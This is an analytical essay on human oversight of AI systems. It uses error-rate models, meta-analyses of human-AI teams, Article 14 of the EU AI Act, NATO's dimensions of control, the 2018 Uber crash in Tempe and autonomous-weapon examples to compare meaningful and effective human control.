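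The hospital also cannot infer the pharmacist's efficacy, r, from how often she intervenes. If she changes no orders in a month, the program may have made no mistakes, or she may have missed every mistake it made. Her efficacy depends on what she would do if a dose were wrong, so the hospital can measure it only in cases where the dose is wrong.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have taken the last step by holding fire. But given their display and training, the first two probabilities were already very low.

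### When an overseer lowers accuracy

Correcting errors is only half of what an overseer does, because she can also overrule the system when it is right. Let e be the share of the program's doses that are wrong, r the share of those errors that the pharmacist corrects, and w the share of right doses that she spoils by changing them. Of every 1,000 doses, 1,000e are wrong, and she puts right a fraction r of them. The other 1,000(1 − e) are right, and she spoils a fraction w of them. Her net effect on accuracy is therefore

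e·r − (1 − e)·w.

Suppose r = 0.5, as in the example above, and she wrongly changes three in every hundred correct doses, so w = 0.03. The table shows the results for 1,000 doses as the program's error rate falls while r and w stay the same.

| Program's error rate | Wrong doses | Errors she corrects | Right doses she spoils | Accuracy without her | Accuracy with her |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 50 | 27 | 90.0% | 92.3% |
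| 4% | 40 | 20 | 28.8 | 96.0% | 95.1% |
| 2% | 20 | 10 | 29.4 | 98.0% | 96.1% |

If the program's error rate is 10%, she raises accuracy by 2.3 percentage points. If it is 2%, she lowers accuracy by 1.9 points, even though she is just as skilled and careful, because she has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. She improves accuracy only when the error rate e is above w/(r + w), which is about 5.7% for these values.

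The same condition can be put as a ratio. She raises accuracy only if

r/w > (1 − e)/e.

The left side is how many times more likely the pharmacist is to overturn a wrong dose than a right one, which is about 17. She needs a ratio above 9 if the system's error rate is 10%, and above 49 if it is 2%. Supervising a very accurate system is therefore much harder than supervising a mediocre one, even if the work looks the same.

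If she approves everything, r and w are both zero, so her control is nominal and has no effect on accuracy. If she ignores the program and always uses her own answer, the combined accuracy equals hers. The combined accuracy can exceed both hers and the program's only if she overrules the program more often when it is wrong than when it is right.

The formula treats r and w as fixed, but in practice they will change with e. Sterz and colleagues point out that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, is especially likely when a system works well, because people can then rationally turn their attention to other tasks. So r will probably fall as the program improves, and the errors that remain may also be the subtle ones. But w may fall too, because a person who trusts the program more will overrule it less. Nobody can tell from the formula alone which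 change will be larger, so an overseer's value has to be measured again after each major improvement.

### Errors that cost more than others

The most serious omission is that the formula counts every error equally. A tenfold overdose can kill, whereas changing a correct dose to one that is slightly too low may only slow a recovery. Let C be the cost of leaving one of the program's errors in place, and D the cost of an error that the overseer introduces. Her net benefit is then

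e·r·C − (1 − e)·w·D.

At an error rate of 2%, the pharmacist who lowers accuracy by 1.9 points is still worth having if C is more than about 2.9 times D, which is quite plausible in a hospital. A system's owner could therefore be right to keep an overseer who makes the average result worse, provided that she prevents the errors that matter most. This fits the 2019 definition, which mentions lower risk as well as better performance.

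However, intervening is not always the safer choice. For an air defence crew, firing at a friendly aircraft and failing to fire at a real missile can both be fatal. When both errors are this serious, adding another human check does not necessarily make the system safer.

The formula also leaves out the pharmacist's wages and any delay she causes, including for the doses she approves. It covers only outputs that are either right or wrong, so it doesn't count the benefit of making a bad dose less bad. It also leaves out her effect on later decisions. If she reports the errors she finds and the developer fixes their cause, e falls for every later patient, and this could be worth more than all her individual corrections.

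### Experiments on people and AI together

Whether the performance reading holds in general is an empirical question. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) gave the main early answer. It is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. From 5,126 papers, the researchers selected 74, which reported 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment had to report how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together. The experiments yielded 370 effect sizes.

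The researchers tested for "human augmentation", where the combination does better than the human alone, and "human-AI synergy", where it does better than both the human alone and the AI alone. The performance reading requires synergy. To put accuracy, speed and quality on one scale, the researchers expressed the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

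Combinations of people and AI often outperformed people working alone, with an average effect of g = 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). But on average they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The average hides a large difference that depends on who was stronger. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either (g = 0.46). When the AI alone outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). The second figure matters more for EHC because it measures the effect of adding a person to a machine that is already better at the task. In more than 95% of the systems, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a reviewer who can overrule a system does.

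One experiment they discuss used the same set-up and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. Its results, as percentages of correct answers, were:

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 |
| Classifying images of birds | 81 | 73 | 90 |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. The AI's error rate was 27% in both tasks, so by the net-effect formula, the difference must come from the share of its errors that people corrected and the share of its right answers that they spoiled. People gained 17 percentage points on the birds, so they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors, even if they spoiled none of its right answers. They lost 4 points on the hotel reviews, so they must have spoiled at least 5% of its right answers, and more if they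 corrected any errors.

The type of task also affected how well the combination performed. It showed a loss when people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27) and a gain when they created something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). There were only 34 effect sizes for creation tasks, and the gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Neither explanations from the AI nor statements of its confidence made a significant difference, which is a concern for designers who rely on them to make oversight work.

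### Newer evidence on generative AI

These experiments mostly involved older kinds of AI, and the researchers thought that generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, might do better. They have since tested this in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which pools 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier study.

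Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53, 0.45 to 0.61). In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, which supplied 171 effect sizes, the combinations again did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35, −0.52 to −0.18). When the researchers left out eight outlying experiments, the loss shrank to −0.20. The newer result makes it unlikely that the earlier one was peculiar to older AI. It does not show that combinations have become worse, because the confidence intervals of the two studies overlap.

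The new study revises some details of the earlier one. Having people and AI handle different parts of a task was associated with better results on both comparisons. In 2024 only three experiments had assigned separate sub-tasks in advance, too few to support a conclusion. Explanations from the AI were now associated with greater human augmentation. The researchers treat these findings as exploratory because they tested many factors one at a time without correcting for the number of tests, and because experiments that divide the labour may differ from others in several ways. If the finding on divided labour holds up, the arrangement that performs best may resemble the post office, where the clerk has no influence over the program's share of the work.

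AI agents did nearly all the work of *AutoAnalysis*, from searching for papers to extracting the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage as what they call a sanity check. A second agent, built on another company's model, agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and found no wrong figures in the 30 papers whose data it checked. Errors in the pipeline could shift the estimates somewhat, but they would have to be large and mostly in one direction to turn a loss of 0.35 into a gain. The 2024 study, which used a separate set of papers, also found a loss.

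The limits of the experiments matter more. Effects varied enormously between them, so the average is a poor guide to any one hospital or weapon. Both studies include only peer-reviewed work, and because review takes time, many of the AI systems tested were probably out of date by 2026. Most importantly, the pooled figures measure average performance, so they cannot show whether people prevented rare disasters. Preventing such disasters is the main reason to have an overseer in many high-risk settings.

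The evidence therefore counts against the general claim that people and machines do better together than either does alone, but not against EHC as a goal, because some combinations clearly achieve it. A developer who says that adding a person will improve a system's performance has to show this for that system, and should expect it to be hardest to show where the machine already outperforms the person.

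### What an effective overseer needs

Measuring r and w tells a hospital how well its overseer is doing but not why. For that, it helps to know what an overseer needs. Sterz and colleagues, who come from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law, start from the view that the main objective of oversight is to reduce risk. They hold that a person is effective in overseeing a system if and only if the person has:

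- causal power, meaning the power to make a real difference to the system or its effects;
- epistemic access, meaning sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what the risks are and which action would reduce them;
- self-control, meaning the ability to decide on any available course of action and follow it through;
- fitting intentions, meaning that the person wants to reduce the risks while giving other interests their due.

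"Pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a review procedure in which the reviewer's comments have no effect, do not give a person causal power. The kind of power needed depends on the job. A worker next to a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone checking a program that ranks university applicants may only need to be able to disregard the ranking and report a problem.

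Epistemic access covers noticing and judging in the chain above, and causal power covers much of acting in time. The other two conditions, self-control and fitting intentions, cover failures that the chain leaves out. A person who watches a fleet of driverless vehicles where nothing ever happens will stop paying attention, however good the display and controls are. Sterz and colleagues count this as a loss of self-control, because no normal person could keep concentrating. An overseer of the university program may have all the power and knowledge the job requires but lack fitting intentions, for example if the overseer is racist and marks down applicants of colour whom the program ranked highly.

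Intentions can also go wrong for ordinary reasons. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who must make a hiring program's results fair and also invite only the best candidates to interview. These duties conflict if the manager can correct an unfair result only by inviting people who look less suitable on paper. Accountability can help, because people who have to explain their decisions may pay closer attention. But if they must file a report after every override, they may let a doubtful output stand. Suppose the pharmacist skips one in five of her corrections to avoid the report. Then r falls from 0.50 to 0.40, and the program's error rate must be above 7%, instead of 5.7%, for her to improve accuracy.

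One simple remedy is for overseers to form their own view before they see the system's output, since seeing it first makes people look for information that agrees with it. Another is training that exposes overseers to the system's mistakes, which can help them recognise such mistakes later. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research on job design, adds that designers may be unable to stop someone with bad intentions, but that motivating and satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

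Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible. They conclude that an overseer is effective if and only if he or she is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. Their notion of self-control is the guidance control on which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven built their theory of meaningful human control (MHC). They also treat "effective" and "meaningful" oversight as synonyms, so their account combines elements that the 2019 distinction separates. Its objective, reducing risk, belongs to effective human control (EHC), while most of its conditions come from the theory of responsibility.

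One weakness of the four conditions is that they describe a person's position and attitude, not the results. The pharmacist has the power to change doses, knows her field, concentrates and means well, yet she lowers accuracy when the program errs only 2% of the time. Sterz and colleagues could reply that her knowledge is insufficient in that case, but they deliberately leave open how much is sufficient, since it varies with the setting. Their definition therefore cannot settle whether changing 3% of correct doses to wrong ones is too many, which depends on the error rates and how much harm each kind of error does. The conditions are more useful for finding out why an overseer fails and what to change.

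### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design AI systems it classes as high-risk so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The oversight measures must suit the system's risk, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system or identify them for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to carry out.

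The provider must supply the system in such a way that the people overseeing it are able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a halt in a safe state.

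The first three abilities are for noticing and judging, and the last two are for acting. Sterz and colleagues find that the list largely matches their own conditions, except that it barely addresses intentions directly. They criticise it as a loose collection that puts a stop button alongside something as vague as understanding a system's limits. It includes only one of many psychological biases, and it covers the system's output but not the input, which an overseer may equally need to understand. They expect that courts will have to work out what "effectively" means, and warn that technical standards based on such a vague list may not survive a legal challenge.

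Article 14 is closer to the efficacy reading than to the performance reading. To reduce risk, it requires that people be able to understand, override and stop the system. It does not require human and machine together to outperform the machine alone, and it sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. A provider could therefore comply even if overseers lowered the system's average accuracy. Allowing this is defensible, because some errors do much more harm than others. But a regulator cannot tell directly from the article's list of abilities whether overseers who lower accuracy are preventing serious harm or only adding mistakes.

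One stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. A deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 reported matches are false, and that each verifier independently rejects half of the false matches and 3% of the true ones. By the formula, one verifier stops 10 false matches and wrongly rejects about 29 true ones, while two verifiers stop 15 and wrongly reject about 58. The second verifier is therefore worthwhile only if acting on a false match is at least about six times as bad as missing a true one. It may well be for someone who might be wrongly arrested. But the rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The benefit will also be smaller if the same resemblance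 tends to fool both verifiers.

The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days before that date. Its preamble cites delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national supervision. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. The wording of Article 14 did not change.

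The Act will generally cover a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A private employer could therefore keep using an older hiring program indefinitely without meeting Article 14, as long as nobody significantly changes its design.

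## The six conditions both kinds of control depend on

A person cannot improve a machine's results, or fairly be held responsible for them, if the machine acts too fast to follow or does not respond to its controls. The NATO team that made the 2019 distinction described human control using six dimensions, which apply to both meaningful human control (MHC) and effective human control (EHC): freedom of choice, ability to affect the system, time, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and ability to predict its behaviour. A later NATO group built on these dimensions for four years, and *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish, draws on that group's work to describe each one briefly.

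### Being able to act

Freedom of choice is the degree to which the user can choose from all the available courses of action. It ranges from having every option open to only being able to approve what the machine proposes. MHC needs this freedom because it is unfair to blame someone for a decision that could only go one way. EHC needs less of it. The right correction has to be among the options, but removing some wrong ones may help, as in the experiments where people were more accurate when choosing from a shortlist.

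Boardman and Butcher named four ways in which freedom of choice can be limited: directly, indirectly, culturally and through workload. All four could affect the hospital pharmacist who checks a program's doses. The program might accept only three doses for each drug, which limits her directly. It might accept any dose but display its own prominently and put the patient's kidney results two screens away, which limits her indirectly. Her department might regard people who override the program as difficult. Or she might have so many orders to check that she can only finish them by approving them all. In the last three cases she is formally free to enter any dose, so an inspector who looked only at the software's permissions would find nothing wrong.

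The ability to affect the system ranges from none, as with a stop button that is not connected to anything, to direct command of every movement. Boardman and McNeish include prior control, in the form of limits that the user sets in advance. MHC needs this ability because people cannot fairly be held responsible for what they had no power to change. On the efficacy reading, EHC largely consists of it. This condition fails when an enemy jams the communications link, or when one person must supervise more machines than they can handle.

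The person needs enough time to take in information, decide and act. A commander planning a mission may have days, but a crew defending a ship against an incoming missile may have no time, in which case prior control may be the only kind possible. MHC will often need more time than EHC. An operator can recognise a false radar track in seconds if the display is good, but judging whether an attack would do excessive harm to civilians takes longer. Too much time can also weaken EHC if the person uses it to delay a response that was already correct.

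### Knowing enough to act well

Understanding the situation means knowing enough about what is happening to make an informed choice. A person who presses a button whenever a light comes on is at the low end. At the high end, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of researchers, asks in its *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* that a commander have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area" when starting an attack.

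MHC and EHC can require knowledge of different facts. An operator may be able to check whether a weapon has correctly identified a vehicle's engine, and so catch the weapon's technical errors, without knowing that the vehicle is a school bus. An operator's understanding can also become outdated during an attack, for example if civilians enter the area or a soldier surrenders.

Understanding the system means knowing what mode it is currently in, how good its information is and why it recommends what it does. A user with very little of this understanding does not know whether the machine is waiting for permission. MHC requires it so that people know what they are answering for, and EHC requires it so that they can tell a sound recommendation from a bad one. The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW), a research group, told diplomats in 2019 that operators need not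 understand the software, but that the design and interface must let them understand why the system produced a particular outcome.

Prediction concerns what the system will do next, or would do in other circumstances. A user may know what mode a car is in but not how it will behave in fog. MHC requires prediction because it is hard to blame people for harm they could not foresee, and because anyone who sets limits in advance relies entirely on prediction. EHC requires it so that people can step in early, and leave the system alone when it is about to do the right thing. In the F-18 case, the tactical director could affect the launchers, but he did not foresee that ordering them to ready would make one of them fire. Prediction is even harder when several AI systems interact, because together they may behave in ways that none of them does alone.

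### Where MHC and EHC overlap

| Dimension | What MHC needs it for | What EHC needs it for |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | Making the decision the person's own | Having the right correction among the options |
| Ability to affect the system | Answering only for what one could change | Making corrections take effect |
| Time | Weighing moral and legal reasons | Correcting an error before it does harm |
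| Understanding of the situation | Knowing who may be harmed and whether the law allows it | Noticing that an output is wrong |
| Understanding of the system | Knowing what one is answering for | Knowing when to trust the system |
| Ability to predict its behaviour | Foreseeing harm and setting suitable limits | Stepping in early, or not at all |
| **Left out of the six** | **A person who accepts responsibility** | **A gain over the machine alone** |

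The last row shows why the six dimensions do not guarantee either kind of control. An operator can have all six and still lack meaningful human control if the company's lawyers have told her that someone else will be responsible for any accident. Eklund's *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems* gives a similar list from the weapons debate, including understanding of the weapon and of the environment, predictability and the ability to intervene, but adds accountability. Effective human control can also be missing, since the pharmacist may have plenty of time, knowledge and power and still make a program that rarely errs less accurate.

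The overlap is also greater on the efficacy reading of EHC than on the performance reading. The post office clerk, for example, improves the combined result without having any influence over the program. But the six dimensions matter on either reading for anyone who is supposed to correct a machine.

### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. An operator, or safety driver, sat behind the wheel to monitor the road and take over in an emergency. The timeline below comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

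| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian; system classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Laser sensor detects an "unknown object"; system treats it as stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
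| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in its lane; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in its path; recognises an emergency and withholds braking for one second, with no alert | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still withholding braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
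| 0.02 | Disengages at 39 mph | Starts to steer left |

She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The operator had freedom of choice and the ability to affect the system. She could take over immediately by braking, steering, accelerating or pushing down a red knob. She had done so 19 minutes earlier, three seconds after an alert that the system was disengaging.

She also had the means to understand the situation. Street lights lit the road, and from the moment the car first detected the pedestrian, nothing blocked her view. But she was streaming a television show on her phone, against company rules, and had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. So she did not know anyone was in the road until about a second before impact.

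That also deprived her of the time to act. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond. This estimate may be slightly too high for someone supervising automation, who may first wait to see whether the car will brake by itself. Uber expected its operators to intervene in an emergency only if a collision was imminent, not because the system had misclassified something. Yet the system gave no signal when it detected an imminent collision. Uber had introduced the one-second pause because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The pause was supposed to give the operator a chance to take over, but the alert came only after it ended.

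She generally understood the system well enough. She had completed at least three weeks of training, which covered the system's limitations, and the investigators ruled out her knowledge of how it worked as a factor. But the tablet in the car, which showed the route and the car's movement, did not warn her that the classification kept changing.

Prediction was harder. Operators often met people crossing away from crosswalks, and their training prepared them for it, so she could foresee the hazard. But to foresee this failure, she would have had to know that the software did not expect pedestrians to cross there, and that it discarded an object's tracking history each time it reclassified the object. She had driven the loop 73 times in autonomous mode, and, as the NTSB points out, people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail.

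Whether the operator had the six conditions therefore depends on how one reads them. Several of the NATO descriptions concern what the system offers, such as whether it "allows" the user enough time. By that standard she had most of the six conditions, but the clear view available to her did not help because she was not looking. An assessment has to establish what operators actually notice on an ordinary shift. The six conditions do not separately include attention or motivation, which Sterz and colleagues cover with self-control and fitting intentions.

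### Why both kinds of control failed together

Uber relied on the operator for a task that its software could not do, so her inattention undermined both MHC and EHC. A person in the road is a compelling reason to brake. The software did not classify the woman in the road as a pedestrian or predict her path in time, and by the time it detected an emergency, its design prevented hard braking unless braking would avoid the collision entirely. Only the operator could have made the car respond properly to that reason, so the tracking condition of MHC failed when she looked away.

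EHC failed because the driver's presence did not reduce the risk. Uber's set-up, including the driver, may even have been less safe than an ordinary Volvo. Uber switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking whenever its own system was driving, because the radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movement. With its automatic braking on and no response from the driver, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed the sensors worked perfectly, but an independent track test also found the standard car either avoided a dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

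The tracing condition may have held in the Uber crash even though tracking did not, because there were probably people who could fairly answer for it. The operator could have watched the road, and managers could have known about the system's limits. The NTSB, which does not assign legal fault, named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a much better excuse, given their display and training.

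### Control by design and control in use

The operator's phone use does not explain why her employer relied so heavily on her attention. The iPRAW scheme, to which the NATO team mapped its six dimensions, separates what designers provide from what organisations do with it. According to Digital Watch's *The human role in LAWS*, an account of a 2018 event on lethal autonomous weapon systems, control by design consists of technical features that enable human control, such as an interface, and control in use consists of procedures. Both must help people understand the situation and intervene.

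iPRAW's situational understanding covers both the environment and the state of the system, so it includes the two NATO dimensions of understanding and much of prediction. Freedom of choice and the ability to affect the system belong to intervention. Time is necessary for both.

In Tempe, intervention by design was good, since a touch of the brake was enough to take over. Procedures supported intervention too, because operators had to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. Understanding was weak by design, because the system gave no early warning of an emergency. It was also weak in use, because supervisors rarely looked at the recordings from Uber's operator-facing cameras. About five months before the crash, Uber had also gone from two operators per car to one, who then had to log events on the tablet as well as watch the road.

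When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it changed both sides. A new camera system alerted operators who looked away for several seconds and reported them to a supervisor. Uber also put a second operator back in the car, partly to help keep watch. Retraining staff alone would have left the design weakness in place.

Peter Asaro, speaking for ICRAC, welcomed iPRAW's distinction between design and use but added that ultimate responsibility for force lies in the specific context of its use. In Asaro's view, a commander who uses a well-designed interface is still responsible. The Delft account is more permissive, because a designer who understands the system and expects to answer for it can satisfy the tracing condition.

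### Degrees, thresholds and trade-offs

Boardman and McNeish emphasise that the dimensions are matters of degree. Others list similar conditions as requirements. ICRC (2019), for example, holds that supervising an autonomous system requires situational awareness, enough time to intervene and a mechanism for doing so. These positions are compatible, since a person can have more or less time and understanding, but a particular task needs a certain amount of each. When Boardman and McNeish turn the dimensions into example system requirements, they use the word "sufficient" and leave each project to decide how much is sufficient.

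The threshold depends on what the machine does autonomously. iPRAW compares two weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. One only intercepts incoming munitions, and the other also fires back at their source. Suitable design and continued supervision could be enough for the first, but the second requires someone to understand the situation at the source and make a legal judgement before the weapon fires.

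Up to a point, strength in one dimension can make up for weakness in another. Suppose that a car is travelling at speed v towards a person at distance d, and can brake at a constant deceleration a. The operator can wait at most

t = (d − v²/2a) / v

before braking and still stop in time. The Uber car came out of a curve about 243 feet from the point of impact, and police tests indicated that it could brake at 0.92 g. At 44 mph, t is about 2.7 seconds. (The NTSB's figure from the same point is 1.9 seconds, apparently because it allowed for the full 2.1 seconds that the car takes to stop, which leaves some distance to spare.) At 25 mph, the top speed at which Uber resumed testing, t is about 6 seconds. An operator who looked down for five seconds on leaving the curve would be over two seconds too late at the higher speed, but would still have about a second at the lower one.

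The speed limit is a form of prior control that compensates for a lapse of attention by giving the operator more time. A timely warning could give her some of that time by helping her notice sooner. But if she never looks up and nothing alerts her, no amount of time is enough, because noticing is the first step in the probability chain.

Limits on where and when a system operates can make up for poor prediction in a different way. iPRAW calls this "boxed autonomy" and points out that these limits may reduce the harm from unpredictable behaviour but do not make the system more predictable. A commander who keeps a weapon over an empty stretch of sea may not need to know exactly what it will do, unless a passenger ferry enters the area.

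MHC allows fewer trade-offs than EHC. If a program is reliable enough, a hospital may get better results by leaving the pharmacist no choice but to approve the program's doses. Her approval would not make her responsible for them, however well she understood the program. Someone else would have to answer for the decision to rely on the program, and that person would need the relevant freedom and understanding.

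### Evidence for the six dimensions

The NATO team said in 2019 that its dimensions still needed validation. Boardman and McNeish treat them as a foundation and report no test of them. In January 2026, a NATO research group under the same panel published another study of MHC (GovConExec, 2026). According to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*, the study presents a model of how methods of control interact. Such a model could help explain the trade-offs between dimensions, but it would also need testing.

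Other groups' lists give the dimensions some support. ICRAC, the ICRC, iPRAW and Eklund all include knowledge of the situation, and the last three explicitly include the ability to intervene. But they took part in or drew on the same debate about weapons, so their agreement is weaker evidence than separate experiments would be. Another reason for caution is that explanations, which are supposed to improve understanding of the system, made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis of experiments on people working with AI.

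A direct test would vary one condition while holding the others as steady as possible, and measure how many of the system's errors people corrected and how many correct outputs they made wrong. This would be difficult because the conditions affect each other. For instance, a heavier workload reduces both freedom of choice and time. The test would also measure only the contribution to EHC. Counting errors cannot settle whether the same conditions are enough to make someone fairly answerable, because that is partly a moral question.

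## Whether meaningful control requires effective control

In the Tempe crash, meaningful human control (MHC) and effective human control (EHC) failed together. Perhaps they always do, because there can be no MHC without EHC. Liu and Xu come close to this when they write that realising MHC demands building EHC into a system's design. An argument for the claim might run as follows:

1. A system is under MHC only if some person can fairly answer for what it does.
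2. A person can fairly answer for what a system does only if that person's acts or omissions help to determine it.
3. If a person's acts or omissions help to determine what a system does, that person has EHC over it.
4. Therefore, a system is under MHC only if some person has EHC over it.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Premise 1 follows from the definition of MHC. Premise 2 relies on a common view of blame. *Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, 2024) lists three conditions for blaming someone, which philosophers widely accept while disagreeing about the details. The person must be a moral agent, must have performed the action or caused its consequences, and must have known, or should have known, that it was wrong. Premise 2 needs only the second condition, the causal one.

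Premise 2 does not require that the person could have changed the outcome. *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024) points out that guidance control, the theory behind the Delft account of MHC, ties responsibility to control without requiring that the person had an alternative. For example, an engineer might limit a delivery robot to walking pace, unaware that a colleague's script would have set the same limit an hour later if she had not. She could not have prevented the limit, but she set it for her own reasons and can answer for it.

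Whether premise 3 is true depends on what EHC means.

### A judge who makes the results worse

On the performance reading, EHC requires human and machine together to achieve better results than either would alone. Suppose a country's law requires a judge to make bail decisions. A program predicts which defendants will fail to return to court, and tests show that following it would lead to the wrong decision in 10% of cases. The judge sees the prediction, hears the defendant and decides for herself. She is wrong in 13% of cases. She knows the program's weaknesses, gives reasons for every decision, and has to justify her decision if a defendant appeals.

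The judge's actions determine what happens to each defendant, but the program would make fewer mistakes without her. Premise 3 is therefore false on the performance reading. The conclusion is also false, because the arrangement looks like a clear case of MHC. The decisions respond to the reasons the law treats as relevant, and the judge understands what she is answering for.

One could object that counting wrong decisions is the wrong measure of performance. The law may give defendants a right to be heard by someone who can be persuaded, and the program alone would not respect that right. If respecting it counts as part of the result, the judge may improve the result. But if the right always outweighs accuracy, she improves the result however many mistakes she makes. The performance reading would then no longer be an empirical claim, because no experiment could show that a human overseer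 had failed.

A better objection is that a sufficiently bad judge would not have MHC. If she tossed a coin, her decisions would not respond to any of the relevant reasons. So MHC requires some competence, but the amount does not depend on how good the program is. Suppose the developer releases a new version that is wrong in only 5% of cases, while the judge is still wrong in 13%. Her error rate is now 8 percentage points higher than the program's, instead of 3. But she still hears the same arguments, applies the same law and answers to the same court of appeal, so it would be strange to say that she has lost control of her decisions.

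The extra mistakes are still serious, since some of them send people to jail who should have gone home. A legislature might reasonably find them unacceptable and let the program decide instead. It would then give up MHC over bail decisions for the sake of accuracy, which it could only do if the judge had MHC before the change.

### A defence that nobody can override

On the efficacy reading, EHC requires that a person's actions actually change what the system does. If that person must be the operator and must act while the system is running, automatic safety systems are a counterexample to the claim that meaningful control requires effective control. An active protection system shoots down rockets fired at an armoured vehicle. A rocket fired from 150 metres away at 300 metres per second arrives in half a second, so nobody in the vehicle can assess the threat or stop the interception. But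 the commander decides beforehand whether to switch the system on and in which directions it may fire, and keeps soldiers on foot out of the danger area.

Wood (2026) argues that a system can be under meaningful human control even if nobody can guide or override it after deployment. People can limit what it can do by limiting its hardware, since a weapon carrying a single grenade cannot bring down a tall building. They can also choose when and where to use it and set its targeting parameters, such as which sensors must agree before it fires. His main example is an anti-tank weapon that combines radar with sensors for sound and ground vibration. It can reliably tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or use it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be driving their machines.

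Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules for a weapon, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. He holds that MHC requires people only in the policy loop, provided they are competent and know the weapon's limits. Researchers at the University of York describe a similar progression for civilian systems, from operating a machine, to being able to override it, to relying on an "automated off switch". When something goes wrong, an automated car might pull over by itself, while a ship might have to keep sailing for days to reach port, or stay where it is and wait for help. The people in charge then need assurance, or justified confidence that the system is safe and that the human controls are effective and reliable.

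Having the final say does not guarantee control either. Wood contrasts systems that extend a person's will with systems to which people hand it over. An analyst who approves targets recommended by a program may see the recommendation first, trust it more than his own judgment and approve everything. Wood considers this more dangerous, morally and legally, than some autonomous weapons, because the person who deploys an autonomous weapon has to think through the whole attack beforehand. He presents the contrast as a first sketch and does not claim that every decision-support program has this effect.

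People who require human control over each attack will reply that the active protection system is not under MHC. Wood calls such a requirement "a ban in disguise" because it would rule out missile defences that armies have used for decades without much objection. This is a good argument against anyone who makes MHC a condition for using any weapon. But someone who holds the strict view could openly exempt defences against incoming munitions and keep the requirement for everything else. They would then mean something narrower by "meaningful human control" than the tracking and tracing conditions, which the protection system can satisfy.

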